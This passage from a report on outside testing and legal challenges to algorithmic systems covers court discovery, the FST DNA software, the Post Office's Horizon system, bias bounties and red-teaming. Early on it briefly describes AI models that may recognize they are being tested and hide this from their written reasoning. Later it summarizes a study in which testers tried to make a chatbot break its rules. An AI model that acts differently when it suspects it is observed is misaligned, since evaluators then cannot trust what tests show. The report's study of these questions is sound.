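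A challenger without records of real use has to invent test conversations, so the tests may show failures that rarely happen in real use or miss some that do. Such records can reveal both errors, and developers already use them in their own tests. TechNews' *OpenAI「部署模擬」以真實對話模擬實際上線環境，提前找出 AI 風險* (2026) describes how OpenAI has an unreleased model answer a sample of past conversations with its released models, so that the model is less likely to notice that it is being tested.

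Apollo Research (2026), an organization that tests AI models for deception, argues that outside evaluators also need to see a model's internal activity, because the model may recognize a test without mentioning this in its written reasoning. Apollo would benefit from such access, but its argument is reasonable, since internal activity might show signs that the model has recognized a test when its written reasoning doesn't.

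### Protecting the developer's secrets

The usage records, weights and internal documents that challengers need to see are also what a developer most wants to keep private. Courts have dealt with similar conflicts for decades, especially in patent cases, where the opponent is often a direct competitor.

The usual safeguard is a protective order, as in Pickett's case. It may restrict a document to the other side's lawyers and named experts. For source code, the order often requires a review room, where the opposing expert reads the code on a computer with no internet connection and can print only a limited number of pages. The company learns the expert's name in advance and can object, for instance because the expert works for a competitor. The court can fine or otherwise punish anyone who breaks the order.

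The conditions under which an expert inspects the code can determine whether the review is useful. Under the terms that Cybergenetics offered Pickett, for example, an expert could read the code but not run it on test cases. An expert who may bring in testing software and leave it running overnight can do much more without taking any secrets away. Having a company representative in the room, or logging the expert's searches, may also reveal the defense's strategy.

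A court can instead appoint a neutral expert, who examines the system and reports to both sides. This limits how many people see the secret and costs a poor defendant less. But the expert has no stake in finding a flaw and may not know which questions matter to the defendant. One remedy is to let the challenger list the tests and have the expert run them.

A judge can also examine the material in private. This works for an email, or for deciding whether a document contains a trade secret. It works poorly for a large program, because few judges could find an error in one and the challenger cannot point out what the judge missed. Of these three methods, only the protective order lets someone with a motive to find flaws examine the material.

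*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests other methods for audits of leading AI companies. Part of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict nondisclosure agreement, and an AI model could summarize material too sensitive to share. Summaries seem less suitable for a challenger, who would have to trust whoever chose the model and wrote its instructions. The paper also notes that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and hired security testers.

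### Training data and chat records in the copyright suits

Lawsuits by authors and newspapers against AI companies show how these protections work when both sides can afford good lawyers. In 2024, OpenAI and a group of authors suing it in California agreed on terms for inspecting its training data. The authors' representatives would sign a nondisclosure agreement, then inspect the data in a secure room on a computer without internet access. They could not bring phones or other recording devices.

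In New York, OpenAI gave lawyers for *The New York Times* and other newspapers virtual machines (simulated computers) to search its training data. In November 2024, the lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased search results from one of these machines, and that their experts would have to repeat a week's work. They said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a change to the machine's settings that the newspapers had requested. Whoever was at fault, challengers who search on an opponent's equipment risk losing their work, so they should at least be able to keep their own backups.

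By 2025 the dispute had moved on to usage records. The newspapers wanted to know how people used ChatGPT and how often it reproduced their articles. They first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. It later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the newspapers' work. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and in January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order.

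If OpenAI selected the conversations, the newspapers would have to trust its judgment of what was relevant, and would not see the conversations in which nothing went wrong. Without those, nobody can calculate how often a flaw occurs. But the users had no part in the lawsuit, and removing names does not always make a conversation anonymous, because people write about their health, families and jobs. The court relied on the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order to limit the harm to their privacy.

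Discovery can also bring out facts that no test of a model would show, such as where the developer got its books. A suit by authors against Anthropic revealed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training the models was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

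These suits are only a partial guide to challenges by affected parties. The plaintiffs wanted to prove that developers had copied their work, which does not require showing that the model makes errors. They also had more money than most challengers. *The New York Times* reported spending $10.8 million on its AI litigation in 2024.

### Trade secrets in criminal cases

Criminal defendants have more at stake than newspapers and sometimes get less access. A *privilege* is a legal right to withhold information even if it is relevant to a case. Courts developed the trade secret privilege mainly in business disputes. In 2015, one of the California rulings on Cybergenetics' list applied it against a criminal defendant, who could see the source code only after showing that it was necessary to the defense.

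The law professor Rebecca Wexler argued against this practice in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018). She mainly argues that trade secret law exists to stop competitors from taking a company's ideas unfairly, and criminal defendants are not competitors. A protective order can deal with the remaining risk of a leak, as it does in civil suits between competitors, and the rules of criminal discovery already exclude irrelevant requests. Wexler argues that if a trade secret privilege existed in criminal cases, companies would claim it too often, and courts would in effect value companies' property above defendants' liberty.

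Developers reply that a court can punish a leak but cannot make the information secret again. Few people understand forensic software, and an expert who reads a program's code for the defense may later help design a competing program. Even an honest expert could not forget what was in the code. Developers, including Cybergenetics, also say that testing a program on known samples is a better way to judge its accuracy than reading its code.

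The danger that experts will later join a competitor is a reason to choose them carefully and restrict their later work through protective orders. It does not explain why a newspaper's experts may inspect a company's secrets when a defendant's may not. The argument for testing the program instead of reading its code is stronger, since badly written code can still produce accurate results. But it holds only if the defense has a runnable copy and samples like the one in the case. If a fault affects only rare samples, reading the code may be the only practical way to find out which samples to test.

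### The European right to an explanation

European law instead gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions about them. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, a person can ask a company whether it made such a decision and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved." In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 on how this right applies when the company claims a trade secret.

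A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet suggested that she could not afford it. She asked how the agency had reached that result. The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in terms she could understand. The agency could not do this just by giving her a complex formula, but it might be enough to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

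If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot exclude every trade secret from disclosure in advance.

The ruling makes it harder for a company to refuse an explanation by claiming trade secrecy, and it applies to people who have not been charged with a crime. But it doesn't give them access to test the system. The customer could learn that the agency had her old address or gave great weight to her age, but not whether its scores were accurate for people like her. An explanation is probably most useful as a clue that she could take to a consumer group or regulator able to investigate further.

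### Protecting the challenger

Many challengers have no court to protect them. A tester who opens an account with an AI company accepts its terms of service, which often forbid attempts to get around safeguards or copy the model's behavior. The company can close the account or threaten to sue. The artist Reid Southen lost access to the image generator Midjourney after showing that it could produce near copies of film scenes. Zaccour and colleagues cite AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that abandoned an investigation of Instagram's algorithms under pressure from Instagram's owner, Facebook (now Meta).

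Such cases probably discourage other people from testing, though nobody can measure how many tests they have prevented. A legal threat can stop a volunteer even if the company would lose in court, because the volunteer may not be able to afford a defense.

A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects testers who act in good faith. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies commit to taking no legal action against good-faith research that follows accepted rules for disclosing flaws, and to no longer closing researchers' accounts for such work. To make the account protection workable, a university or other independent body could approve researchers in advance, or researchers could appeal suspensions. This would prevent a company from favoring friendly testers.

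Several AI companies already promise not to sue people who look for security weaknesses, usually as part of their bug bounty programs. Longpre and colleagues found that these promises often left out other research, such as tests for bias, and that companies kept the power to decide who had acted in good faith. Companies could also change their promises unless a law prevented it.

American law offers partial protection. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act criminalizes unauthorized access to computers. In 2020, a federal judge ruled that researchers who planned to test job websites for discrimination would not break this law just by violating the sites' terms of service. In 2022, the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. Copyright law also forbids breaking some digital locks. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to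 recommend an exception for research on bias and other harms in AI models, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control over accounts, not from the ban on breaking digital locks. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, protects employees of large AI developers who report serious dangers, but not outside testers.

In Europe, the Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give data access to approved researchers, who can come from universities or civil society groups. Zaccour and colleagues note that a platform has to justify a refusal and cannot rely on commercial interests alone. But the Act was written for platforms such as Instagram, and it would not help an applicant rejected by a hiring program.

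Some people who otherwise favor cooperative audits support proposals for wider protection. Bommasani and colleagues say that safe harbors can bring out information beyond what developers choose to disclose. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, still lists safe harbors among the measures that governments and developers need to put in place. It proposes limiting them to auditors who follow established good practice and avoiding a "liability gap," in which nobody holds a tester accountable for causing real harm, perhaps by exposing patients' records.

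That condition could exclude the people with the strongest motive to search. A patient who suspects that a chatbot gave dangerous advice may never have heard of the established practice. A rule based on conduct would suit such people better. It could protect anyone, regardless of what they stand to gain, who avoids harming other users, takes no more personal data than the test requires, and gives the developer time to fix a dangerous flaw before publishing it.

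## How defense counsel and other litigants test software and what they have found

A defense lawyer who wins access to a program still has to decide what to test. Abebe and colleagues proposed robust adversarial testing, in which the defense chooses both the test cases and the standard the program must meet. The method is meant to measure how well the program works on cases like the defendant's, which neither code review nor a general accuracy study can show.

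### Robust adversarial testing

Measuring how often a program gives wrong answers requires running it on samples with known answers, as developers and crime laboratories do in validation studies. A California appeals court that denied a defendant access to TrueAllele's code in 2015 thought such studies and expert testimony were enough to judge the program's reliability (ABA Journal, *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*).

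Abebe and colleagues think validation studies leave a gap, because the samples tested may differ from the defendant's. A program that does well on DNA from two people may do badly on DNA from five. Mark Perlin of Cybergenetics co-wrote seven of the eight TrueAllele studies listed in a federal review, and the eighth thanks him for his comments. But independent researchers would not close the gap, because they too must choose which samples to test.

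The formal definition has three parts. *A* is the program. *Q* is a distribution of inputs, such as two-person DNA mixtures containing 100 to 200 picograms of DNA. The function check(*A*, *Q*) gives "Pass" if the program performs acceptably on those inputs and "Fail" if it does not. The defense chooses a family *F* of such distributions, and the program passes the whole test only if

check(*A*, *Q*) = Pass for every *Q* in *F*.

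Good results on one kind of input therefore can't make up for bad results on another. Suppose a laboratory tests a program on 1,000 samples, the defendant's sample contains DNA from four people, and the defense sets a maximum error rate of 5%.

| Samples | Number tested | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Four-person | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| All | 1,000 | 24 | 2.4% |

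The program meets the limit overall but not on the defendant's kind of sample. Chance is unlikely to explain the failure, because the 95% confidence interval for the error rate on four-person samples is about 9% to 24%.

The defense builds the family from features of the client's sample. If that sample contained 100 picograms of DNA, for example, the defense might collect all known samples with 95 to 105 picograms. It then does the same for other features, such as the number of contributors, and for combinations of features. The federal review lists more than 20 factors that affect these programs, and 20 factors make 190 possible pairs.

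The narrower the match, the fewer samples remain. Under the proposal, a program fails if too few remain to estimate its performance with confidence. A program that makes no errors needs at least 59 matching samples to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 5%. Abebe and colleagues argue that a lack of suitable samples may itself show that nobody has tested the program enough. They concede that very large or very specific families would rule out all statistical software.

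Running more tests also makes a sound program more likely to fail at least one by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing the program, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 20 tests is 64%. A court should therefore ask how many tests the defense ran, as well as which ones the program failed.

The formula lets the defense choose only inputs that it already knows will make the program fail. Abebe and colleagues rely on the law of evidence to prevent this. American courts exclude irrelevant evidence, so prosecutors could probably keep out a test on five-person mixtures if the client's sample came from two people. The rule helps less when experts disagree about whether a sample came from three people or four. The proposal does not settle what happens when prosecutors dispute the defense's choices, so a judge would have to decide.

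### Why defenders rarely run such tests

For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people in American public defense between December 2022 and August 2023. Most were public defenders, and the others included technologists and a scientist who helped them. Jin had worked on the proposal for robust adversarial testing, and some interviews used a storyboard of a defender carrying out such a test.

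Many obstacles came up before any test could begin. Several participants believed that police had concealed their use of face recognition. With DNA software, the laboratory's report might indicate that a program had interpreted the sample, but some lawyers did not know which phrases meant this. Some records did not exist. One defender said that police were required to keep a screenshot of only the first eight of about 200 face recognition results.

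Participants also described laboratories that ran DNA software only on the prosecution's theory of the case. The prosecution might want to know how well the evidence fits a mixture of DNA from the defendant and two strangers, while the defense might want to replace one stranger with the defendant's brother. Defense lawyers without their own copy of the program had to ask the laboratory for another run. Some laboratories then told the prosecutors about the request, which revealed the defense's strategy.

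When lawyers came close to a serious challenge, prosecutors or the software company sometimes withdrew the evidence, or prosecutors offered a better plea deal. A defender has a duty to take the best result for the client, even if the flaw stays hidden and the next defendant has to start again. Several participants had mixed feelings about this.

Money and expertise were also scarce. Many people who understood the software worked for its developers or for the government. In one participant's jurisdiction, outside experts had to wait until a case ended to be paid. Participants also thought that judges often deferred to police and prosecutors, and that jurors mistook a very large likelihood ratio for certainty.

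The study was small, recruited people partly through the researchers' contacts, and included only people on the defense side, so it can't show how common these problems are. It does show that defenders need much more than a good testing method. One defender told Jin and Salehi that the difference between having in-house experts and not having them was "night and day." Abebe and colleagues suggest that scientists write general statements of known flaws for lawyers to file in court, and build ready-made tests for widely used programs. They also want governments to pay for technical staff in public defenders' offices.

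### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner runs the city's DNA laboratory. In 2011, it began using its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), to judge how strongly a DNA mixture pointed to a particular person. The laboratory had tested FST on 439 mixtures of known origin. A panel of DNA experts that advises the state's forensic commission unanimously recommended FST in 2010, but ProPublica reported that the panel did not have access to the source code.

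Soon after the laboratory started using FST, its staff found a mathematical problem that could skew results. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reports that they took the program offline, rewrote parts of it, and returned it to casework in July 2011 after a "performance check." They did not tell the commission or repeat the full validation study. The laboratory then used FST in about 1,350 cases before replacing it at the start of 2017.

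For years, defense lawyers asked state judges for the code and did not get it. Torres, an attorney at New York's Legal Aid Society, recounts how a colleague, Clinton Hughes, got help from college interns to build a program meant to do the same calculations. Hughes ran it on the laboratory's validation data. The two programs agreed in many cases but not all, and the lawyers could not tell which one was wrong.

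In 2016, federal judge Valerie Caproni became the first judge to order the laboratory to give the defense FST's code. The defendant was Kevin Johnson, whose DNA, according to FST, was probably on two guns found in his former girlfriend's apartment. Nathaniel Adams, later Pickett's expert, read the code and found a function the laboratory had not disclosed. A protective order stopped him from describing it publicly until October 2017, when Caproni lifted the order at ProPublica's request.

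The function discarded some of the DNA evidence. Programs like FST compare a person's DNA with a mixture at several locations, each of which comes in different variants. At each location, FST added up the frequencies of the variants in the mixture. If the total reached 97% in any of four ethnic groups, FST ignored that location, even though it might have helped the defendant, for instance if the defendant had a rare variant that the mixture lacked.

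Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, including Adams and Hughes, measured the effect in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (2019) by running FST with the function on and off. The function discarded data in 104 of the laboratory's 439 validation mixtures, or 23.7%. The researchers then compared 40 of those mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them, making 28,000 comparisons. They report that the function turned five correct results into false inclusions, which wrongly supported the view that the person had contributed. Four results changed the other way.

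However, the paper's detailed table shows 23 false inclusions both with the function on and with it off. The function changed which innocent people FST implicated, but not how many, and it made the evidence against some of them look stronger. It also led FST to miss a few real contributors.

In *An examination of aspects of the probabilistic genotyping tool*, Gasston, Kruijver and colleagues (2020) built a near copy of FST and also found mixed effects. Discarding a location usually favored people with rare variants but often hurt people with common ones. The laboratory called Adams's criticisms stylistic and stood by FST. "Stylistic" seems too mild for a change that affected almost a quarter of the laboratory's own test samples, but the evidence doesn't show that FST was generally biased against defendants. Adams found the function by reading the code, and only later tests showed how much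 it mattered.

The legal results were also mixed. Johnson pleaded guilty and received a 28-month sentence. In 2020, New York's highest court considered a murder case in which the trial judge had admitted FST's results without a hearing on whether scientists generally accepted the program. Writing for the majority in *People v Williams*, Fahey (2020) called this an error and said that having the same body as FST's only developer and only user was "an invitation to bias." But the conviction stood because other evidence included a video and an eyewitness. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore agreed that a hearing was necessary but defended the state's review of the program. The court did not rule that FST's results were always inadmissible (*The New York Court of Appeals Returns*, 2022). Later in 2020, another New York appeals court reversed a conviction that involved FST and ordered a new trial, according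 to the New York Appellate Digest (2020).

The discovery also helped defendants elsewhere. New Jersey's appeals court gave Pickett's lawyers access to TrueAllele's code in 2021, taking into account that earlier code reviews had found problems in other DNA programs, including FST. A successful challenge can therefore make later ones easier, but only if its findings become public.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

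In 2000, Britain's state-owned Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. The subpostmasters who ran the branches had to make up any shortfall in their accounts. Many said Horizon showed losses that had never happened. The Post Office blamed carelessness or dishonesty and prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters.

In 2012, after pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight to investigate. Their 2013 interim report said they had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems, but it disclosed two defects that had affected 76 branches. Their later work was more critical, and they complained that the Post Office withheld documents. The Post Office ended their contract in 2015. Although this was a cooperative audit with limited access, it gave the subpostmasters leads for the next stage.

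A group of 555 people, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, then sued the Post Office. In April 2016, their lawyers asked for the "Known Error Log," in which Fujitsu, the company that ran Horizon, recorded problems and how to deal with them. They also asked for internal memos about a Horizon bug that Second Sight had mentioned. Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, records that the Post Office's lawyers first replied that the log was irrelevant and referred to such documents with the words "if they exist." In October 2016, they accepted that the log existed but still called it irrelevant. In 2017, the Post Office argued that the log belonged to Fujitsu, that the Post Office did not control it, and that nothing in it could affect the accuracy of a branch's accounts.

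The claimants eventually got the log and many other records. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, which the Post Office wrote for its own use, notes that the Post Office produced 218,000 error records two weeks before the experts' reports were due. Each side had its own expert. Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020) reports that the experts agreed on several answers before the trial, but not on the central dispute.

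In December 2019, Fraser ruled that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its replacement, introduced in 2010, was only slightly better at first. Both versions carried a material risk of causing false shortfalls, and both sometimes did. *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019) lists 29 problems or groups of problems. At least five did not affect branch accounts, but others affected them for years. Fraser found that one flaw, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, had effects from 2000 to 2010.

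The records also showed that, contrary to what subpostmasters had heard, Fujitsu staff could remotely alter or delete a branch's data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Before 2009, the system kept no log of such access. From the existing records, Fraser estimated that staff had used these powers about once a day over the life of the system.

In the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019), lawyers concluded that the Post Office had "lost on virtually every point" except the reliability of the version of Horizon then in use. The Post Office settled the case for £57.75 million, most of which went to the claimants' legal and funding costs. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds more in 2024.

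Horizon was a conventional program, not AI, which made some of its flaws easier to establish. Engineers could often trace a false shortfall to a particular fault, fix it, and record the fix. An AI model's wrong answers may not come from any single faulty instruction, so its developer might log only that a kind of failure keeps happening.

The operator's records are probably important in disputes over AI systems too. A subpostmaster could see one unexplained shortfall but not the same shortfall in other branches. Similarly, a patient who gets bad advice from a chatbot sees only their own case, while the developer may have thousands of complaints. Cost is also an obstacle in both kinds of dispute. The claimants could afford their case because they joined together and outside investors paid for it, which few people with a complaint about an AI system could arrange.

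### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers to help elderly and disabled people live at home. Until 2016, nurses visited each person and used their own judgment to recommend weekly hours. The state then began feeding the nurses' answers to a questionnaire into a program, which sorted people into groups with fixed hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been receiving 56 hours of care a week. The program cut this to 32, although her condition had not improved.

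Academic researchers had developed and published the sorting method, and other states used related tools. But a sound method can produce wrong results when a company turns it into software or a state uses it for a new purpose.

Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, represented people whose hours had fallen. Through the lawsuits, he learned how the program worked and which answers affected the result. The company that built the state's version had left out diabetes-related problems. It had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. De Liban also objected to how some questions worked. For example, an assessor could record that a person with an amputated foot had no foot problems.

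In the experiment by Block and his co-authors, adversarial procedure worked better when the party in the right had a clue. De Liban's clients had a good clue because their hours of care had dropped while their needs stayed the same. Even without understanding software, they could tell that something in the new procedure for setting hours must have caused the cut, and they could start there.

In 2018, a state judge stopped Arkansas from using the program because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change. Most of the program's flaws did not decide the case. The state could therefore adopt another automated system if it followed the right procedure, and it introduced a new assessment in 2019. The litigation did more to expose the flaws than to establish how accurate a replacement should be.

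### A machine learning system in court

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in California, Derek Mobley argues that the AI features in Workday's hiring software discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used the software and never got an offer. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed him to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

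The decision let the applicants bring their claims together but, like the *Miles* ruling on face recognition, did not settle whether the software was flawed. Combining the claims could still make testing possible, because thousands of applications could show whether the software rejects older applicants more often than younger ones with similar qualifications.

Robust adversarial testing would have to change for such a case, because nobody knows for certain which applicants an employer should have hired, whereas a laboratory can mix DNA from four known people and check the program's answer. The challengers could instead choose several kinds of job as the family *F* and require similar selection rates for older and younger applicants in each. The parties would then have to argue about which applicants were similar, and Workday could object that a difference in rates has a legitimate cause.

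### Rules on computer evidence

Proposed US Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would make some challenges easier. It would require a party that offers a machine's output without an expert witness to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony. The judge would ask whether the output was based on enough data and on reliable methods, properly applied. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. A committee of the federal courts published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rule is not in force and, on the usual rulemaking timetable, could not take effect before December 2027.

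Even if the courts adopt the rule, it would leave many of the problems in this section unsolved. It would not give the defense a copy of the program, and it would not apply when police used face recognition only to find a suspect and prosecutors never offered the result as evidence. It would also have made little difference to FST, because laboratory staff testified about its results and the rules for experts already applied.

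English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Until Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999, prosecutors had to show that the computer was working. *The use of the word robust* (2019), from the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London, contrasts the presumption with software licenses, in which suppliers warn that their products contain errors.

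The presumption makes sense for a trivial fact, such as the time on a receipt, because proving that every computer worked would waste the court's time. It is much harder to defend when the operator has the error records and the accused does not. The subpostmasters needed evidence of faults to challenge Horizon, but that evidence was in logs they had not seen. Shin would instead put the burden on the party with better information.

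In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*, a speaker said that courts' reluctance to accept that Horizon was unreliable was a main reason for more than 900 wrongful prosecutions. The bill became law in June 2025 and left the presumption in place. Between January and April that year, the Ministry of Justice had separately asked for evidence on reform.

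### Challenges that found little or nothing

FST, Horizon and the Arkansas program are well known because challengers found flaws in them, so they cannot show how often adversarial scrutiny succeeds. They might be three successes among five serious challenges or five hundred, and there is no public register of the others.

Some challengers got good access to the software and found little. In *State v. Chun* (2008), experts examined the source code of a breath-alcohol tester used in New Jersey. The state's Supreme Court ordered some changes, including a fix for an error that could arise when police took a third breath sample, but found the device reliable overall. In 2012, after drivers in Minnesota won a code review that affected thousands of cases, that state's Supreme Court upheld a finding that its machine measured alcohol reliably. The main exception was a fault that could make the machine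 wrongly report that a driver had not blown enough air. Breath testers have a much narrower task than most AI systems, so these results are weak evidence about how many flaws a similar review of an AI model would find.

TrueAllele has also survived challenges. In *People v. Wakefield* (DiFiore, 2022), New York's highest court upheld a trial judge's finding that scientists generally accepted the program's approach. The trial judge had held a hearing first, unlike the judge in *Williams*. But a program can be generally accepted without anyone having measured its error rate on a particular defendant's kind of sample, so it could pass the court's test and still fail the one that Abebe and colleagues propose.

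A failed challenge may also mean that the challenger had too little access. The Post Office, for example, sued the subpostmaster Lee Castleton over a shortfall of £22,963.34. In January 2007, after hearing from a Fujitsu employee, the judge found that Horizon was "working properly in all material respects," as Post Office Scandal's *Ecce Chambers* recounts. Castleton lost and went bankrupt. More than a dozen of the problems on Fraser's later list date from before that ruling. They show that the court's general confidence in Horizon was wrong, though they don't prove that a bug caused Castleton's shortfall.

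Missing cases can bias the record in both directions. Challenges that find nothing attract little attention, which makes adversarial scrutiny look more successful than it is. But when prosecutors withdraw software evidence or offer a plea deal, a promising challenge can end before anyone finds out whether the program was flawed. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether the prosecutors feared what a test would show or only wanted to avoid the expense of a hearing.

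## Testing by people from affected groups

Most people harmed by an AI system will never sue, but many can still test the system. Advocates of such testing say that people who live with a harm know where to look for it and recognize it when they see it. Those are separate abilities. A wheelchair user may be the first to try a photo app on pictures of wheelchairs, but anyone can see that the app has cut the wheelchair out. An insult phrased as a compliment is easier to elicit than to notice, and outsiders may miss it.

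If affected people do find more flaws, this could be because of their knowledge, their motive or their number. Suppose a flaw concerns a group that makes up 1% of users, and one in ten members would notice it during a test session. With 20 testers from the group, the chance that at least one notices is 88%. If nobody outside the group would notice, a company picking users at random would need about 2,100 testers for the same chance. A company can therefore make up for testers' lack of knowledge by using more of them, but the number needed rises as the group gets smaller.

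How a developer or regulator should involve testers from affected groups depends on why their testing works. If their knowledge matters most, a company can hire a few people from each group. If the number of testers matters most, it can open the system to the public. If testers search harder because they bear the harm, they also need enough freedom to follow their own suspicions.

### Everyday auditing

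A popular service has many users who can test it without being paid. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) use that term for cases where users detect and investigate a system's harmful behavior during ordinary use. Typically, someone notices a problem and tells others, who propose explanations and test them. In the best case, the company then fixes the problem. In an ordinary crowdsourced audit, by contrast, researchers choose the tasks and pay people to do them.

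Shen and colleagues argue that users find problems that formal audits miss because auditors cannot foresee every setting and may lack the background to recognize a harm. In one of their examples, a company's team spent many months removing gender and racial bias from its image-captioning software. After release, the team learned that the software labeled mosques and synagogues as "churches."

A well-known case began in September 2020, when a PhD student, Colin Madland, posted on Twitter a picture of himself beside a Black colleague. Twitter's software cropped the preview to show only Madland, who is white. Other users tried their own test images, and many concluded that the software preferred white faces. Twitter had said that it tested the software for bias before using it. Madland did not belong to the group he thought the software disfavored. He came across the flaw while posting about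 Zoom's failure to recognize his colleague's face.

Users' own tests did not all give the same result. One user ran 92 trials with faces on plain white backgrounds, and the software favored Black people. Others suspected that it cropped photos of women to show their bodies. When Twitter's researchers checked 100 photos of each gender, the software cropped away from the head in no more than three of either set, usually because of something like a number on a sports jersey. This was a small test by the company of its own product, so it isn't conclusive, but it shows why suspicions need checking. Shen and colleagues chose cases in which users had found something to investigate, and nobody has counted the suspicions that proved unfounded.

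In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies that had involved users in looking for harmful behavior. The practitioners wanted to understand how users experienced problems, make up for their own teams' blind spots, and gather evidence that would help them argue for fairness work inside their companies.

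The team had trouble recruiting people with the relevant experience and guiding them without steering them toward what it already knew to look for. Majority voting could also hide the bias the team was trying to find. Suppose 100 people rate a caption, eight of them use wheelchairs, and all eight object along with five others. The caption would pass a majority vote because 87% of the raters saw nothing wrong.

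### Twitter's bias bounty

Twitter responded to the complaints about cropping with its own review. For *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra joined photos of two celebrities side by side and recorded which person the software picked as the focus. They tested 10,000 random pairings for each of the six combinations of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. A fair result would be close to 50%. The software favored women over men and, less strongly, white people over Black people. It picked white women over Black men 63.5% of the time.

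The review covered only those four groups because the researchers dropped any group with fewer than 100 photos. They recommended ending this kind of cropping, and by May 2021 Twitter had largely stopped using it for standard photos on phones.

In the summer of 2021, Twitter offered prizes for finding harms its own review had missed, in what it called the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty. It opened the contest to anyone with an account at HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and supplied the cropping model and code (*Algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, 2021). Entrants had about a week. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) reports that Twitter had eight entries a few hours before the deadline and about four times as many by the next morning. The five prizes ranged from $500 to $3,500.

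Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, won first prize for finding that Twitter's software favored young, slim and lighter-skinned faces. Other winners found that it rarely focused on people in wheelchairs, favored emojis with lighter skin, and was more likely to show English text than Arabic script in memes. Twitter's own review had compared white and Black people but had not tested for the other biases.

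The rules did not require entrants to belong to the groups they tested for, so the contest does not show that lived experience led to the findings. It is better evidence that a few dozen outsiders will ask questions that three employees did not. In practice, entrants had to be able to run the code, so a wheelchair user who could not program might have thought of the winning test but been unable to enter it.

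For the entry *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, Verő, a Cambridge computer scientist, tested the software on photos of homes and possessions from families with different incomes. Verő expected it to favor the richer families, but it tended to pick the poorer family's rooms and the richer family's small objects, such as soap and books, perhaps because it scored clutter, shine and logos highly.

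Entrants graded themselves before the judges did. Verő claimed 20 points for stereotyping, 15 for erasure, 20 for under-representation and 8 for harm to reputation, or 63 in all. Verő then added up factors for damage (1.2), affected users (1.3), likelihood (1.3), justification (1.0) and clarity (1.5), and multiplied:

63 × 6.3 = 396.9.

Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, praised the attention to social context but objected to giving extra points for the number of people affected. Costanza-Chock gave the example of trans people. They are a small part of the population, so the rule would discourage entrants from looking for flaws that harm them. On Verő's reading of the formula, cutting the factor for affected users from 1.3 to 1.0 would lower the score by only about 5%, to 378, but that could still keep an entrant from winning one of the five prizes.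 The organizers seem to have felt that the scoring was incomplete, since they added honorable mentions for important findings that had not scored well enough to win.

### Matching testers to the targeted group

The bounty had no comparison group, but a larger experiment at Google DeepMind did. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 225 people try to make a chatbot break rules and 286 rate or arbitrate the results, and many people did both jobs. The experiment produced 8,360 conversations in January 2024, all in English and all by US residents.

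Each tester received computer-generated instructions that specified which rule to break, how aggressive to be and what kind of user to imitate. Testers chose the topic themselves. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also specified a target group by race, gender or both, and members of that group carried out half of these attacks.

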